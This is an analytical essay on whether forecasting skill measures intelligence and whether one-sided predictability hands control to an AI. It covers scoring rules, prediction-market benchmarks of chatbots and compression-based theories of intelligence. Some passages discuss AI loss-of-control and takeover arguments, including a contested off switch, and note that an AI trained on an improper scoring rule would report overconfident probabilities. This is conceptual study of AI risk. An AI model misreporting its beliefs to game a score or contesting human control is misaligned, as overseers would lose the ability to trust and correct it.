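# Predictive accuracy as a measure of intelligence, and whether being predictable to a rival means losing control

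## The two claims and the argument that joins them

Prediction means assigning probabilities to outcomes before anyone observes them. A weather service that gives rain a 70% chance tomorrow is predicting, and so is a chess player who expects the knight to retreat. Some arguments about dangerous artificial intelligence (AI) make two claims about prediction. The first is that predictive accuracy measures intelligence, and the second is that power over a rival comes from foreseeing its moves. Together, these claims lead to the conclusion that if someone builds a machine that predicts better than people do, people will lose control to it.

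A person can hold either idea without the other. One can admire good forecasters without thinking that forecasting confers power, since an intelligence officer may know the hour of an invasion and have no army to meet it. One can also expect a poker player with a readable face to lose his money without having any view on what intelligence is.

### Prediction as the measure of intelligence

Elon Musk, who founded the AI company xAI, stated the first claim bluntly on the social network X on 28 February 2026, as Dataconomy reported: "Prediction of the future is the best measure of intelligence." He was responding to that day's air strikes on Iran. Three days earlier, The Jerusalem Post had published an exercise in which it asked four chatbots to name the day of a hypothetical US strike on Iran and repeatedly pressed them to narrow their answers. According to *كيف توقع "جروك" موعد الضربة على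 إيران؟*, an article in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, xAI's chatbot Grok named 28 February from the start. ChatGPT moved from 1 March to 3 March, Gemini settled on a window from 4 to 6 March, and Claude ended on 7 or 8 March.

This is weak evidence about Grok. On 19 February, President Trump had announced a deadline of 10 to 15 days, which pointed to the first week of March, and all four chatbots guessed dates within a few days of that. With several guesses so close together, it isn't very surprising that one was right.

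Musk's claim doesn't depend on the Iran episode, though. He gives his reasoning in a longer version, which Medial reposted without a date. When somebody says that a person or an AI is very intelligent, he suggests asking how good its predictions are, because "if its predictions are not very good, it's not that smart." He adds that predicting well takes critical thought about the past and a constant effort to be less wrong. His argument has some merit, because a forecast can be checked against what happens, however eloquently it was made.

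The claim has also become stronger as it spread. According to the marketing blog Gapingvoid, Trump repeated it as a Musk quotation, but with "definition" where Musk's 2026 post has "measure". A fever is a decent measure of infection, but a person can have one for other reasons. Similarly, if accuracy is only a measure of intelligence, a system might score well without being intelligent in the ways people worry about. The argument about losing control depends on something close to the stronger reading, in which predicting better is what makes one party more intelligent.

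The best-known pessimists about AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, don't hold this view, at least not in its pure form. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), describes prediction as one of two parts of the work that intelligence does. The other is steering, which means choosing actions that bring about a wanted outcome.

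### Prediction as power over a rival

The second claim, that being predictable to a rival means losing control, has a less well-known history. One early statement of it is *More on predicting agents*, a short post on LessWrong, a forum where people have long argued about AI risk. The forum user sbenthall probably wrote it in November 2014. It opens with "I stand corrected" and reads as a sequel to sbenthall (2014), *prediction and capacity to represent*, which readers had objected to.

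The post lists two things that a predictor needs: observations of the other agent, and the capacity to model that agent accurately enough. It suggests that one way to think about the relative intelligence of two agents is to ask which can predict the other, and illustrates this with a toy game between polynomials. It also says that "one way" for an agent to have a "decisive strategic advantage" over an adversary (roughly, an edge large enough to settle the contest) is to be able to predict the adversary when the adversary can't predict it. The post says little about how this advantage arises, except that adversaries would exploit an agent's simplicity.

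In the essay *Autonomy, Freedom and Control*, Samuel Ratnam argues directly from one-sided prediction to lost control, without assuming a superintelligence. Corporations and governments use surveillance and data collection to build ever better models of people, while their own systems stay opaque to the people they model. As a result, he argues, these systems steer people's choices without people being able to influence them in return. Two of his four remedies address prediction, by making the would-be controllers more transparent and giving them less data. The other two address people's power to act. Individuals can build their own tools, and groups can coordinate to withhold the cooperation that companies and states depend on.

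Ratnam borrows much of this from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who spent decades asking what sort of free will is worth having. In *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, Dennett (2019) describes free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which people keep only by hiding their thinking from anyone who would like to turn them into puppets. This supports the second claim, but Dennett adds that many people have inflated a sensible wish for privacy into a desire for absolute unpredictability, which nobody needs. He seems right, since a woman is no less free because her friends can predict what she will order for lunch. Being predictable becomes a problem when someone who wants to manipulate her can foresee the choices that matter.

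### The joined argument

Put in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. The better an agent predicts, the more intelligent it is.
2. A more intelligent agent can predict a less intelligent one, and the less intelligent one can't predict it in return.
3. An agent that can predict a rival without being predictable to that rival has a decisive advantage.
4. Therefore the predictable side loses control.

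This argument is a reconstruction, and none of the writers above asserts all of it. Musk asserts that prediction measures intelligence but, in the statements quoted here, draws no conclusion about rivals. The LessWrong post supplies the two middle steps, the ranking of agents by who can predict whom and the advantage that follows, but does not say that anybody loses control. Ratnam supplies the conclusion about losing control but does not rank anybody by intelligence.

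The argument draws on sources that use "intelligence" in different senses, which causes a problem. Musk measures it by accuracy about the world at large, such as the date of a military strike, whereas *More on predicting agents* measures it by accuracy about one particular opponent. A system might beat every human forecaster on wars and elections and still have little idea what a secretive rival will do, since by the post's account it would also need observations of that rival. Using the post's definition throughout makes the second step true by definition, but then a high score on forecasting questions no longer shows that a machine is more intelligent in the relevant sense. If we use Musk's measure instead, we can rely on the forecasting scores, but we have to show that general accuracy carries over to rivals who may be hiding, bluffing or changing their minds.

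A decisive advantage also doesn't guarantee that the opponent loses control. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the chess program Stockfish, which drives the board towards checkmate whatever clever moves its human opponent finds, "short of turning Stockfish off". Stockfish has about as decisive an advantage as anything could have, yet its opponent still controls the computer it runs on. A defender of the argument will answer that chess is a narrow contest, and that in a wide enough one, control of the off switch is also contested. That may be right, but then much of the argument depends on how wide the contest is, which the four steps don't mention.

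Another argument reaches the same conclusion without mentioning prediction. The essay *AI as the slightly unbeatable opponent* defines intelligence as the ability to choose what happens despite barriers and active opposition. According to the essay, it follows from this definition alone that if people build something with more of that ability than all humans have, it will decide what happens.

The essay gives an example from competitive gaming, with illustrative numbers for a team game in which an average player is rated 2,000 to 2,500 and the best about 14,000. Suppose every extra 1,500 points triples a team's odds of winning. Adding a top player to one side of an otherwise even match at 2,000 then triples that side's odds eight times, to 6,561 to 1. The top player achieves this by making fewer mistakes and doesn't need special insight into what a given opponent will do next.

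This shorter argument is hard to fault as logic, but its conclusion depends almost entirely on its definition of intelligence. It leaves open whether a machine that engineers could build would meet that demanding definition, however well it forecasts. The argument still matters, because refuting the argument from prediction doesn't show that advanced AI is safe.

### Control, and losing it

The argument now depends on what control is. From here on, this report follows the definition in Dennett's earlier book *Elbow Room* (1984), which says that A controls B to the extent that A can bring B into whichever of B's possible states A wants. A driver controls a car in this sense, within the limits of what the car can do. Under this definition, the controller must have wants, the thing controlled must have more than one possible state, and control can come in degrees.

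It also separates control from causation, a distinction Dennett draws in his lecture by comparing remote control with ballistic trajectories. Someone who throws a stone causes its whole flight but can't correct its course after letting go. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone can keep correcting its course until it lands.

Loss of control needs its own definition because it isn't just the same relation seen from the losing side. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) complain, with some justification, that the AI literature constantly discusses losing control but rarely says what people would lose. Most of the definitions they survey describe an AI system that human oversight fails to constrain. Their own definition starts from people, who are in control if they can set attainable goals that wouldn't come about anyway and reliably achieve them. In this report,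 people have lost control when they can no longer bring about, stop or correct what matters to them in a situation or system. This covers both an AI that nobody can switch off and a population that can no longer secure its food supply, whatever the cause.

People can lose control without anything else gaining it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts swamped with fake evidence that people generated with AI. The judges can no longer do what they set out to do, even though no machine has outpredicted them or is running the court. So the conclusion of the joined argument could come true for reasons unrelated to its premises.

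The same paper lists what an agent needs to be in control: the ability to set and reset goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to cope with obstacles, and subordinate parts whose goals fit its overall goal. The list doesn't name prediction, though deciding well will often draw on it.

Prediction and control can be almost entirely separate, as two ordinary cases show. Astronomers can predict a solar eclipse decades ahead, almost to the second, but they can't control it. Chin and colleagues make a similar point about the sunrise, which they count as a foregone conclusion and therefore as something nobody controls. A thermostat, by contrast, controls the temperature of a room with almost no foresight. It switches the heating on when the temperature falls below a set point and off when it rises above, so it can hold a room at 20 degrees through a cold snap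 it had no way to foresee. The only predictive knowledge built into its wiring is that heating warms the room.

That last qualification matters because some formal results imply that control does require something like prediction. Ratnam cites the Good Regulator Theorem, a result from cybernetics (the study of self-regulating systems), which he states as the principle that whoever wants to control a system needs a model of it. On his reading, a thermostat can satisfy the theorem with a very crude model. David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) formally defines control so that controlling something implies being able to infer its state. These results imply that a controller must, in some sense, be a predictor. The joined argument needs the converse, that a predictor becomes a controller, and the eclipse is a counterexample to that.

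The astronomers have no means of affecting what they predict. Ratnam's account allows for this, since he makes the capacity to control depend on both the ability to predict a system and the means to affect it. In his example, a captive with a gun to his head remains free to do as he likes but will probably do as his captor says. The captor can predict that fear will make the captive obey, and he has the gun. A neighbour who watched through the window and predicted the captive's every move just as well would have no control over him, because she would have no means of affecting what he did.

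A defender of the argument can reply that a predictor nearly always has some way to influence a rival, unlike the sun and moon. This is the most promising way to repair the argument, and how well it works depends on what the predictor can do with its knowledge and what the rival can do in return.

Whether the argument holds therefore depends on how to grade a prediction, whether predicting well amounts to intelligence, and how far any agent can foresee another that reacts to it. It also depends on what a predictor gains from a predictable rival, and when the rival does better by being predictable. For AI, it also matters whether people must be able to predict a system to control it.

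## How predictions are scored

Anyone can grade a definite prediction by checking whether it comes true. But most useful predictions are uncertain, and a forecast of an 80% chance of rain is neither right nor wrong if the day is dry. Measuring the accuracy of uncertain predictions requires a rule for scoring probabilities, and some rules that seem natural give forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe.

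### A rule that rewards overconfidence

The simplest way to score a forecaster is to give her the probability she assigned to whatever happened. Suppose she thinks rain has an 80% chance. If she reports 80%, she scores 0.8 on the eight days in ten when it rains and 0.2 on the others, for an average of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. If she exaggerates and reports 100%, she scores 1 on the rainy days and 0 on the dry ones, which raises her average to 0.80.

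The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* uses this example to explain why an AI that engineers trained on the rule would put 100% on its favourite answer every time. (It gives the honest report 0.64 because it leaves out the 0.04 from dry days, but the conclusion stands.)

The same problem arises with other probabilities. If she believes the chance of rain is p and reports r, her average pay is pr + (1 − p)(1 − r). Plotted against r, this is a straight line, so it is highest at one end. She does best by reporting 100% if she thinks rain is more likely than not, and 0% if she thinks it is less likely.

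### Rules that reward honesty

Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects the best score when she reports what she believes. According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025), Brier was the first to look for a rule that a forecaster couldn't exploit by being dishonest, in 1950. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. The log score, which dates back at least to Good in 1952, is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other.

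If an event has probability p and a forecaster reports r, the average penalty under the Brier score is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r², which equals (r − p)² + p(1 − p). The forecaster can't change the second term, and the first is zero only when r equals p, so reporting p gives the lowest average penalty.

For the log score, the average is p log r + (1 − p) log(1 − r). Raising r slightly increases the first term at the rate p/r and reduces the second at the rate (1 − p)/(1 − r). The gain exceeds the loss until r reaches p, after which the average falls, so the best report is again p.

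Here is what a forecaster who believes 80% can expect from four different reports, using natural logarithms.

| Report | Naive rule (higher is better) | Log score (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.62 | −0.526 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.68 | −0.500 | 0.16 |
| 90% | 0.74 | −0.545 | 0.17 |
| 100% | 0.80 | minus infinity | 0.20 |

The scores in the honest row are averages over two outcomes. The 80% forecast gets a log score of −0.22 and a Brier score of 0.04 if it rains, and −1.61 and 0.64 if it stays dry.

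A single dry day gives the 100% report a log score of minus infinity, because the forecaster assigned that outcome zero probability. The Brier score penalizes this error much less. For smaller errors, the Brier score penalizes reports of 70% and 90% equally, while the log score penalizes the overconfident 90% report more. *Contrasting Probabilistic Scoring Rules* (Machete, 2011) shows that this is a general feature of the log score, and that another proper rule, the spherical score, penalizes underconfidence more.

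### Whether one rule is best

The supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues that there is, roughly speaking, "only one really good way" to grade predictions, the log score. Its reason is that a forecaster gets the same total log score whether she answers a question whole or in parts. Suppose she gives a blue sky 80%, and gives dry ground 90% if the sky is blue. She therefore gives "blue and dry" 72%. If both happen, her log scores on the two parts are −0.22 and −0.11, which add up to −0.33, the log score of 72%.

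Brier scores don't have this property. For a question with several possible answers, the Brier score sums the squared errors over all of them, including the answers that turned out false. Our forecaster gives grey skies a 20% chance. If she divides that evenly between dry and wet ground, her Brier score on the combined question is 0.105. If she puts it all on wet ground, her score is 0.125, even though the sky was blue and her view about grey days wasn't tested.

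Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, shows that the log score is the only score that is strictly proper, additive, and dependent only on the probability given to what actually occurred. This is a real argument for the log score, but people can reject the requirements. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, note that atmospheric scientists have wanted credit for near misses. If the temperature reaches 21 degrees, a forecaster who expected 20 seems better than one who expected 5, but the log score rates them equally if both gave 21 the same probability.

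All proper rules give the best expected score to a forecaster who states the true probabilities. The choice of rule still matters because real forecasters are all imperfect, and Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with infinite data. Suppose a flood has a 1% chance each year, and one forecaster says 0.1% while another says 3%. The first gets the better expected Brier score, being off by 0.9 percentage points rather than 2, but the second gets the better expected log score, being off by a factor of three rather than ten.

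A result that Gneiting and Raftery credit to Schervish helps explain the disagreement. Suppose people take a precaution when the forecast probability passes some threshold, which is low when the precaution is cheap and the loss it prevents is large. Under mild conditions, any proper score for a yes/no question amounts to adding up how well the forecast serves people with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, whereas the log score puts far more weight on those near 0% and 100%. Someone who worries about rare disasters therefore has good reason to prefer the log score. But choosing a score on these grounds is a judgement about which decisions matter, so I wouldn't call the ranking of real forecasters fully objective.

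### Calibration and telling cases apart

A single score mixes two abilities, which forecasters call calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. Resolution is the ability to distinguish cases where an event is likely from cases where it isn't.

In a city where it rains on 30 days in every 100, Ann forecasts a 30% chance of rain every day. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated but nearly useless, because she can't tell anybody which days to carry an umbrella. Her Brier score is 0.21.

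Ben says 60% on 40 of the days, and it rains on 24 of them. He says 10% on the other 60 days, and it rains on 6. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is 0.15. Cara makes the same forecasts as Ben, except that she says 90% on the 40 days when he says 60%. Her calibration is poor, but her score of 0.186 is still better than Ann's.

Murphy showed in 1973 how to separate these effects. The Brier score equals the uncertainty in the events, minus resolution, plus a penalty for miscalibration. Ann's score equals the uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Resolution lowers Ben's and Cara's scores by 0.06, which is the squared gap between the rain frequency in each group of days and the overall 30%, averaged over all days. Miscalibration raises Cara's score by 0.036 because she states 90% on days when it rains 60% of the time.

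Miscalibration is usually the easier fault to repair. Anyone who has Cara's records can read her 90% as 60% and get Ben's forecasts, but no relabelling can improve Ann's, because she gives the same forecast every day. Platt scaling makes this kind of repair by fitting a curve to past forecasts and outcomes and using it to adjust new probabilities. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a synthesis of forecasting studies, reports that Phan and colleagues used it to improve a Brier score from 0.0999 to 0.0934.

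### Why different measures produce different rankings

*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) compares several measures on Prophet Arena, a test that gives large language models (LLMs) live questions from the prediction market Kalshi. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so the price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability.

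Raw accuracy, the share of questions on which a forecaster's favoured answer was right, ignores confidence. If Alice says 60% and Bob says 100% for events that have a 60% chance of happening, they will be right equally often, but Alice's expected Brier score is 0.24 and Bob's is 0.40 (lower is better).

A less informative forecaster can be better calibrated. In another of the paper's examples, two events have chances of 90% and 10%. Alice says 100% and 0%, and Bob says 50% for both. Bob is perfectly calibrated, since on average half of the events he gives 50% happen, while each of Alice's forecasts is off by 10 percentage points. But Alice has the better expected Brier score, 0.10 compared with Bob's 0.25.

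Good calibration still matters to anyone who acts on the forecasts and couldn't recover from a disaster. A forecaster who always says 0% or 100% and is wrong one time in a thousand has an excellent Brier score of 0.001. But a gambler who staked everything on each of her forecasts would eventually lose it all.

Market return also depends on the price. Prophet Arena's standard calculation puts $1 on whichever side the forecast implies is underpriced, so when the market price is 50 cents, forecasts of 51% and 99% lead to the same bet. Suppose the event's true chance is 60%. A forecast of 45% is closer to the truth than one of 90%, with an expected Brier score of 0.2625 against 0.33. But the 45% forecast leads to a bet against the event, which loses 10 cents a contract on average, while the 90% forecast leads to a bet on it, which gains 10 cents.

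A more cautious betting rule makes return track accuracy much more closely. Yang and colleagues show that a bettor who values money logarithmically should divide the dollar in proportion to the forecast probabilities, whatever the market prices. If the forecast probability of the actual outcome was p and the market probability was q, the payoff is p/q. The logarithm of that payoff is the forecaster's log score minus the market's. So some of the conflict between return and accuracy comes from the all-or-nothing bet.

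Return also depends on knowing what other people don't. Li (2025), in *How We Score & Rank LLMs in Prediction Markets*, imagines one model that is much better at sports and another that is slightly better at finance. If the crowd already prices sports well and finance badly, the second model makes more money even though the first has the better Brier score.

The measures rank forecasters differently on real questions too. The team scored 23 model versions and the market itself on 1,367 events. GPT-4o came 16th on Brier score and 2nd on market return, while Grok-4 came 6th and 21st. I wouldn't read much into the return rankings, because GPT-4o got back 97 cents per dollar and Grok-4 86 cents, with margins of error of about 10 and 5 cents, so the two ranges overlap.

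Returns are noisy because a few long shots bring in much of the money. The University of Chicago's *Breaking New Ground in Machine Learning and AI* describes one such bet. The model o3-mini gave Toronto's football club a 30% chance of winning, while the market gave it 11%. Toronto won, and the bet paid about nine times the stake.

### What a fair comparison needs

We can say that one agent predicts better than another only if both answer the same questions with the same information, equally far in advance, and we judge both against the same baseline.

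The choice of questions can easily affect a score more than differences in skill do. About three-quarters of Prophet Arena's events were sports. GPT-5's Brier score improved from 0.179 to 0.128 on a subset in which Yang and colleagues cut that share to a quarter. The five models they compared kept their order, which is reassuring only because all five answered the same questions.

Forecasters who choose their own questions can also improve their averages by skipping hard ones, a flaw that the LessWrong page *Scoring Rules and Automated Market Makers* lists. Some tests try to correct for difficulty. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, another forecasting test, ForecastBench, adjusts its Brier-based index for how hard the questions are.

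Scoring forecasters against each other can produce biased results. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) finds that a gambling score used to compare earthquake forecasts is biased, in a direction that depends on which forecasts are included.

Scores also depend on the information each forecaster has. Prophet Arena gives every model the same news and market prices, so that differences in score reflect what the models do with them. Without that control, an agent with a well-placed informant could outscore a more intelligent one. That advantage would distort a comparison of intelligence, but it may be what matters when judging who has power over whom.

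Questions get easier to predict as their resolution approaches. A football result, for example, is much easier to predict in the last minute than a week earlier. On Prophet Arena, several models beat the market far ahead of time, but the market overtook them as the result approached because traders reacted faster to news. Prophet Arena therefore excludes forecasts from the last three hours before resolution. A different cut-off could have changed whether the models or the market scored better.

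Finally, a raw score needs a baseline. Meteorologists often use a skill score, which measures how much of the gap between a reference forecast and a perfect one a forecaster has closed. Ben has closed 29% of the gap if the reference is Ann, who always states the base rate, and 40% if it is someone who says 50% every day and scores 0.25. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when the underlying rule is proper, although for the Brier version the gain from misreporting fades as forecasts accumulate. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, the forecasting platform Metaculus sets the zero of its skill score for AI models at the level of GPT-4o, so a positive score means only that a model forecasts better than GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024.

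## Theories that measure intelligence by prediction

A scoring rule ranks forecasters, but the ranking is evidence of their intelligence only if predicting well is a large part of being intelligent. Several theorists argue that it is, with much more care than Musk's post. They argue mainly that an agent that knew the consequences of each possible action could choose the one that best served any goal, so better predictions help with almost everything. In *Measuring Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems*, the computer scientist David Gamez (2021) argues that a perfect predictor would have "god-like omniscience" and could always plan the actions most likely to achieve its goals. His hypothesis is that if we can accurately measure a system's ability to predict, we can accurately measure its intelligence.

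### Prediction as compression

The oldest mathematical version of this idea comes from Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948. If a predictor gives a symbol probability p, a good code can store that symbol in −log₂ p bits, which is one bit at 50%, two bits at 25% and 0.15 bits at 90%. The length of a whole message is the sum over its symbols. This sum equals the predictor's total base-2 log score with the sign reversed, so the message takes fewer bits to store when the predictions are better.

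Nine days of weather might run wet, wet, dry, wet, wet, dry, wet, wet, dry. Someone who gives rain a 50% chance every day needs nine bits to record the sequence. Someone who knows that two days in three are wet needs 0.58 bits for each wet day and 1.58 for each dry one, or 8.3 bits in all. Someone who spots the repeating pattern and gives the correct outcome a 90% chance each day needs 1.4 bits, a saving of more than seven bits, compared with less than one for knowing the average.

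Arithmetic coding makes these fractions of a bit usable. The sender starts with the range from 0 to 1 and divides it in proportion to the first day's probabilities. She keeps the part for the weather that occurred, divides that part in the same way for the second day, and so on. After nine correct forecasts at 90%, the remaining range is 0.9⁹, or about 0.39, wide. She then sends a number inside that range, which takes fewer digits when the range is wider. The receiver runs the same predictor and repeats the divisions to recover the weather. Rounding to whole bits adds less than two bits to the entire message, however long it is.

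A compressor can also be used as a predictor. If adding "dry" to a file makes the compressed version only slightly longer, the compressor has in effect given "dry" a high probability. In *Language Modeling Is Compression*, Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues (2023) use this to turn ordinary compressors such as gzip into models that generate new data.

*Why We Care About Understanding* (2026) defends an account of understanding as predictive compression. People often object that a program that makes .zip files compresses text without understanding it. The paper's reply is that even file compression depends on some sensitivity to structure. It compares the astronomer Tycho Brahe with a stenographer. Both compress, but only Brahe's compression makes the heavens more intelligible, and the difference lies in how much each can predict from the result. This reply seems fair, but it gives up the simplest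 version of the theory. If two equally short records can differ in what they let people predict, we have to ask what a compressor predicts as well as how much space it saves.

### Solomonoff's ideal predictor

The person who spotted the weather pattern did well because she found the right regularity, but nobody can list in advance all the regularities a predictor might need. In 1964, Ray Solomonoff proposed considering all of them at once. His method, Solomonoff induction, treats every computer program as a hypothesis about what produced the data. Each program gets a weight of 2^(−length), so every extra bit halves it. The method discards programs whose output contradicts the observations and predicts with a weighted vote of the rest.

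Suppose only two programs fit the data so far, one 10 bits long and the other 15, and they predict different next symbols. The shorter one has 2⁵ = 32 times the weight, so its prediction gets a probability of 32/33, or about 97%. If that prediction is wrong, the shorter program is eliminated and only the longer one is used from then on.

The weights are a precise form of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that intelligence tests reward this preference. When a test asks what follows 2, 4, 6, 8, the expected answer is 10, even though the polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next.

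An object is "simple" here if it has low Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a trillion zeros is very simple because a short loop prints it, while most long strings of coin tosses have no program much shorter than themselves. The length depends on the reference machine, the universal computer that runs the programs. But changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one.

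Solomonoff induction guarantees a limit on total prediction error if some program of K bits generates the data. The data never rule out that program, so the mixture always gives the observed data a probability of at least 2^(−K). The total log penalty over the whole infinite sequence is therefore at most K bits. Each time the method gives the true next symbol a probability of 50% or less, the penalty grows by at least one bit, so if the program is 100 bits long, this can happen at most 100 times.

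A similar bound applies to data with real randomness. If a program of K bits computes the true probabilities, the squared differences between its probabilities and the method's add up to at most about 0.35K in expectation. The method's forecasts must therefore converge on the true probabilities.

A single method can learn every computable pattern, which is probably the best formal support for treating prediction as a general ability. But no computer can run this method. It requires finding the programs that fit the data, and no general procedure can determine which programs will eventually produce the right output and which will run forever without producing any.

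*Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (Legg, 2006) proves that for every computable predictor there is a sequence on which it is always wrong. The proof constructs the sequence by running the predictor and, at each step, writing down the opposite of its prediction. The program for this is the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor. Random guessing doesn't avoid the problem, because the construction can pick whichever symbol the predictor gives a lower probability.

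A predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to n must therefore have a complexity of at least about n itself. Legg also shows that some predictors of roughly this complexity can do so. A simple predictor can still learn some very complex sequences, such as a million random digits that repeat forever, but it can't learn all sequences of even moderate complexity.

This rules out a short, elegant program that predicts everything. It also means that no computable predictor is best on every sequence, so the ranking depends partly on which sequences a test includes. The practical importance of this is less clear, because the sequence that defeats a predictor depends on a copy of that predictor. A rival's behavior might depend on the prediction in this way, but the weather does not depend on the forecast.

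### Compression as a test for machines

Even without the ideal predictor, people can measure how well an actual machine compresses. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces this idea from 1999, when Mahoney proposed text compression as an intelligence test, to the Hutter Prize, which Marcus Hutter founded in 2006 for compressing an extract from Wikipedia. To compress an encyclopedia well, a program has to predict its next words, and knowing grammar and facts about the world improves those predictions. An entry's score includes the size of the decompression program as well as the compressed file, because otherwise an entrant could hide the whole text in the program.

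LLMs revived the idea because they learn to predict text. Delétang and colleagues tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model trained mainly on text, on images and recorded speech. It compressed image patches to 43.4% of their original size, compared with 58.5% for PNG, a standard image format. It compressed speech to 16.4%, compared with 30.3% for the audio format FLAC. This is good evidence that learning to predict text can produce a more general predictor. But Chinchilla itself takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so it would lose badly under the Hutter Prize's rules, which use a one-gigabyte text.

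In *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), Huang and colleagues tested whether models that compress text better also score higher on benchmarks. They measured compression by the number of bits each model needed per character of text. Fewer bits mean better compression, so a negative correlation means that models that compressed better tended to score higher. The correlation was −0.881 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, −0.951 for TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, and −0.890 for MMLU, a set of exam questions. When they measured compression on textbooks, which resemble MMLU's questions more closely than general web text does, the MMLU correlation strengthened to −0.930.

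These correlations are very strong, but the paper goes too far in calling the relationship "a universal principle". Developers trained the models in broadly similar ways, and models trained with more computing power and text could be expected to do better on both measures. The correlations show that compression is useful for ranking such models, but not whether it would correctly rank a language model against a crow, or against a program that plans well but knows no English.

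*Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) finds a logarithmic rather than linear relationship in a broader set of programming tests, and criticises earlier studies for treating code as just another kind of language. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) extends the approach to agentic systems, which combine a model with tools and other software. It stresses that a compression result always depends on the data, the model, the computing budget and the way the system interacts with its environment. If a system can look an answer up, the message that specifies the answer becomes very short, because most of the information is already in the system. A score in bits therefore measures how easy a task is for a given set-up, and changing the set-up can change the score.

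### Universal intelligence

The most influential formal definition of intelligence uses Solomonoff's weights but doesn't score prediction. Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter collected dozens of definitions by psychologists and AI researchers and condensed them into one, on which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". The mathematical version is

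Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ).

Here π is an agent and μ is an environment, which responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, and the sum covers every computable environment whose total reward stays within that scale.

If there were only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, their weights would be 1/8 and 1/32. An agent that earned 0.9 in the simpler one and nothing in the other would score 0.113. An agent that earned 0.6 in the simpler one and a perfect 1 in the other would score 0.106. Simple environments count most toward the total, but an agent still needs to do well in many of them to score highly. Legg and Hutter illustrate why they want breadth by comparing the chess champion Garry Kasparov with IBM's Deep Blue. If the rules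 of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, but Deep Blue would be useless until engineers reworked it.

Under this definition, prediction is a means to reward. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed and wins a dollar if she is right, so predicting well is the same as earning reward. In another example, the environment is extremely complex but gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does, so a brilliant forecaster and an agent that does nothing get the same score.

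Across environments in general, though, an agent can rarely choose well without some idea of what its actions will lead to. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI uses a Solomonoff-style mixture to predict the results of every possible course of action, then takes the one with the highest expected reward. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that an agent has the highest possible Υ exactly when it does as well as possible on average over that mixture, which he calls unsurprising because Υ is defined as that average. On this theory, the most intelligent agent both predicts and chooses ideally, which is closer to Yudkowsky and Soares's pairing of prediction and steering than to Musk's claim.

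*Universal Artificial Intelligence as Imitation* (Ortega, 2026) replaces reward maximisation with inference. Its agent learns compact explanations of how outcomes depend on actions, then draws its next action from its own predictions. The agent must not treat its own actions as evidence about the world. Otherwise, it might pick up an umbrella and conclude that rain was likely.

Υ has the same computability problem as Solomonoff induction. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) note that it is "only asymptotically computable", meaning that we can approach the true value but never be sure how close we are. They built a prototype test that estimates Υ from a sample of environments.

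The choice of reference machine causes a deeper problem. In prediction, a bad choice adds a fixed number of bits of error, and enough data makes up for it. In Υ the weights never change, so changing an environment's complexity by 100 bits changes its weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) gives an extreme example. For any computable policy, such as always doing nothing, there is an environment that gives normal rewards as long as the agent follows the policy, but gives none ever again once it deviates. On some reference machines, the program for this environment is so short that the environment gets nearly all the weight. An agent that follows the policy, even if that means doing nothing, then scores almost as high as any agent could.

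AIXI itself would behave just as stupidly if it used such a machine to form its expectations. It would never test the threat, because it would expect to lose everything if it deviated once. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is entirely subjective. A defender can reply that nobody would choose such a contrived machine, and that ordinary programming languages give sensible rankings. That is reasonable in practice, but it makes the definition rely on human judgement about which machines are natural, which a universal measure was supposed to avoid.

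Some critics reject the weighting altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but "cannot sympathize" with the appeal to Occam's razor. The weighting can be partly defended, because anyone who spreads a total weight of 1 over infinitely many environments has to give most of them very little. But this doesn't show that the environments with the shortest descriptions should get the most.

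### Gamez's measure of predictive intelligence

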